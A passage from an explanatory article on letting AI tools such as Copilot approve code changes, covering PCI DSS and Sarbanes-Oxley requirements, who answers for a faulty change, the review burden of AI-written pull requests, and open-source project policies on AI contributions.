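However, the rule applies only to companies that review code manually. The standard's general requirement for code review, which WithPCI also reproduces, allows manual review, automated review or both. If an AI reviewer counts as automated review, which seems likely, a company could meet that requirement without any person reading the code. A company that added a human review after the AI's would probably have to follow the stricter rule for the human review.

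A payment company would still need someone's approval to release code, because PCI DSS has separate requirements for managing changes to live systems.

### Controls over financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the management of US public companies responsible for their controls over financial reporting. The Act doesn't mention code review, so companies and their auditors have to decide which controls on software are adequate.

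They usually strongly emphasize separation of duties. The Garnet Wiki, a guide for engineers, interprets this to mean that the person who writes code can't also approve and deploy it. It recommends at least one reviewer other than the author and a permanent record of who did what. These rules are the guide's interpretation and don't appear in the Act itself.

On this interpretation, the approver must be independent of the author, but it's unclear whether an AI qualifies. Copilot isn't the author of code that a developer wrote, but its approval isn't very independent if the developer can edit its instructions or if the same model helped write the code. Meta avoids the problem by keeping code that falls under the Act out of RADAR. Other companies would be wise to ask their auditors before letting an AI approve changes to accounting software.

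### Who answers for a bad change

Suppose the shop had let Copilot approve pricing changes. Copilot approves the faulty discount function, the author merges it, and customers at level 2 pay too much for a month.

Many developers would say that the author of a change is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote every line. Bauer (2025), in *The executive's guide*, a GitHub article on code review, quotes the machine-learning engineer Jon Wiggins, who thinks that if an agent writes code, "it's on me to clean it up" before his name appears in the project's history. Under this approach, customers and colleagues always have a particular person to ask, and authors have a good reason to understand what they merge.

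But authors have always missed some of their own mistakes, which is why teams began reviewing code. Making authors responsible for everything doesn't help them notice when they and the agent have misread the pricing rule in the same way. It is also unfair if their employer expects them to merge more code than they can read.

Another view is that a reviewer who approves a change shares the responsibility for it. This gives reviewers a reason to read carefully, but only if the reviewer is a person. Copilot can't apologise to customers or be on call when a change causes problems, so if its approval replaces a colleague's, one fewer person is responsible for the change.

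A third view is that the organisation is responsible, because it decides which changes a person must review and how much time reviewers get. In this example, somebody chose to let Copilot approve pricing code. If the shop blamed only the author, it might leave that setting in place and repeat the mistake. Few organisations in LeadDev's survey had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code, so many would struggle to say what they had expected a reviewer to check.

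These views are compatible because each covers a different part of the problem. The author should explain and fix the discount function. A human reviewer, if there was one, should answer for the checks they agreed to make. The shop should answer for letting Copilot approve pricing changes, and should repay the customers. Holding the author solely responsible makes least sense when the organisation has removed the other checks.

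### Who bears the cost of reviewing AI-written changes

Responsibility for a change also includes the work of understanding it, testing it and explaining why it's needed. An author who skips this work leaves it to the reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this extra work "reviewability debt".

Suppose an open-source volunteer has five hours a week for reviews. If authors test their changes and explain them well, each review takes 15 minutes and the volunteer can do 20 a week. That drops to seven if authors instead submit whatever their agents produce and each review takes 40 minutes. The project would fall behind even if each author saved half an hour.

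Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, apparently the same group that described the evidence they want before approving AI-written code. Of these, 78% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited partly from projects where coding agents were known to be active, so these figures may be too high for software teams in general.

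Most respondents were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, the author had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and the explanation made sense for that project. They also wanted the author to answer questions and an identifiable person to maintain the code after it merged. A correct change could fail on all of these points, because a reviewer may not be able to tell it's correct without redoing the author's work.

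Some evidence from actual reviews suggests that AI-written code takes more work to review. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues. In that study, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The difference is modest, and the number of rounds doesn't measure how long each one took.

### Open-source policies

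This burden is especially heavy for open-source projects because anyone can send them code and the reviewers are often volunteers. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found written AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

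Some projects restrict or reject AI-generated code because of concerns about its origin, its quality or who would be accountable for it. Others allow it but hold the contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining it. The second approach is fairer to careful contributors who use AI, but it's harder to enforce because a contributor who is asked why the code works as it does can paste in an answer from a chatbot.

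PyTorch lets GreenLight approve changes only from already trusted maintainers. A person must still approve a newcomer's change, however good the code looks.

This protects the project but does not shorten the wait for newcomers, who may already be at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that pressure from AI-generated contributions lowered one-time contributors' merge rate by 18%. Some of the rejected changes were presumably poor, but others may have come from people who would have become reviewers.
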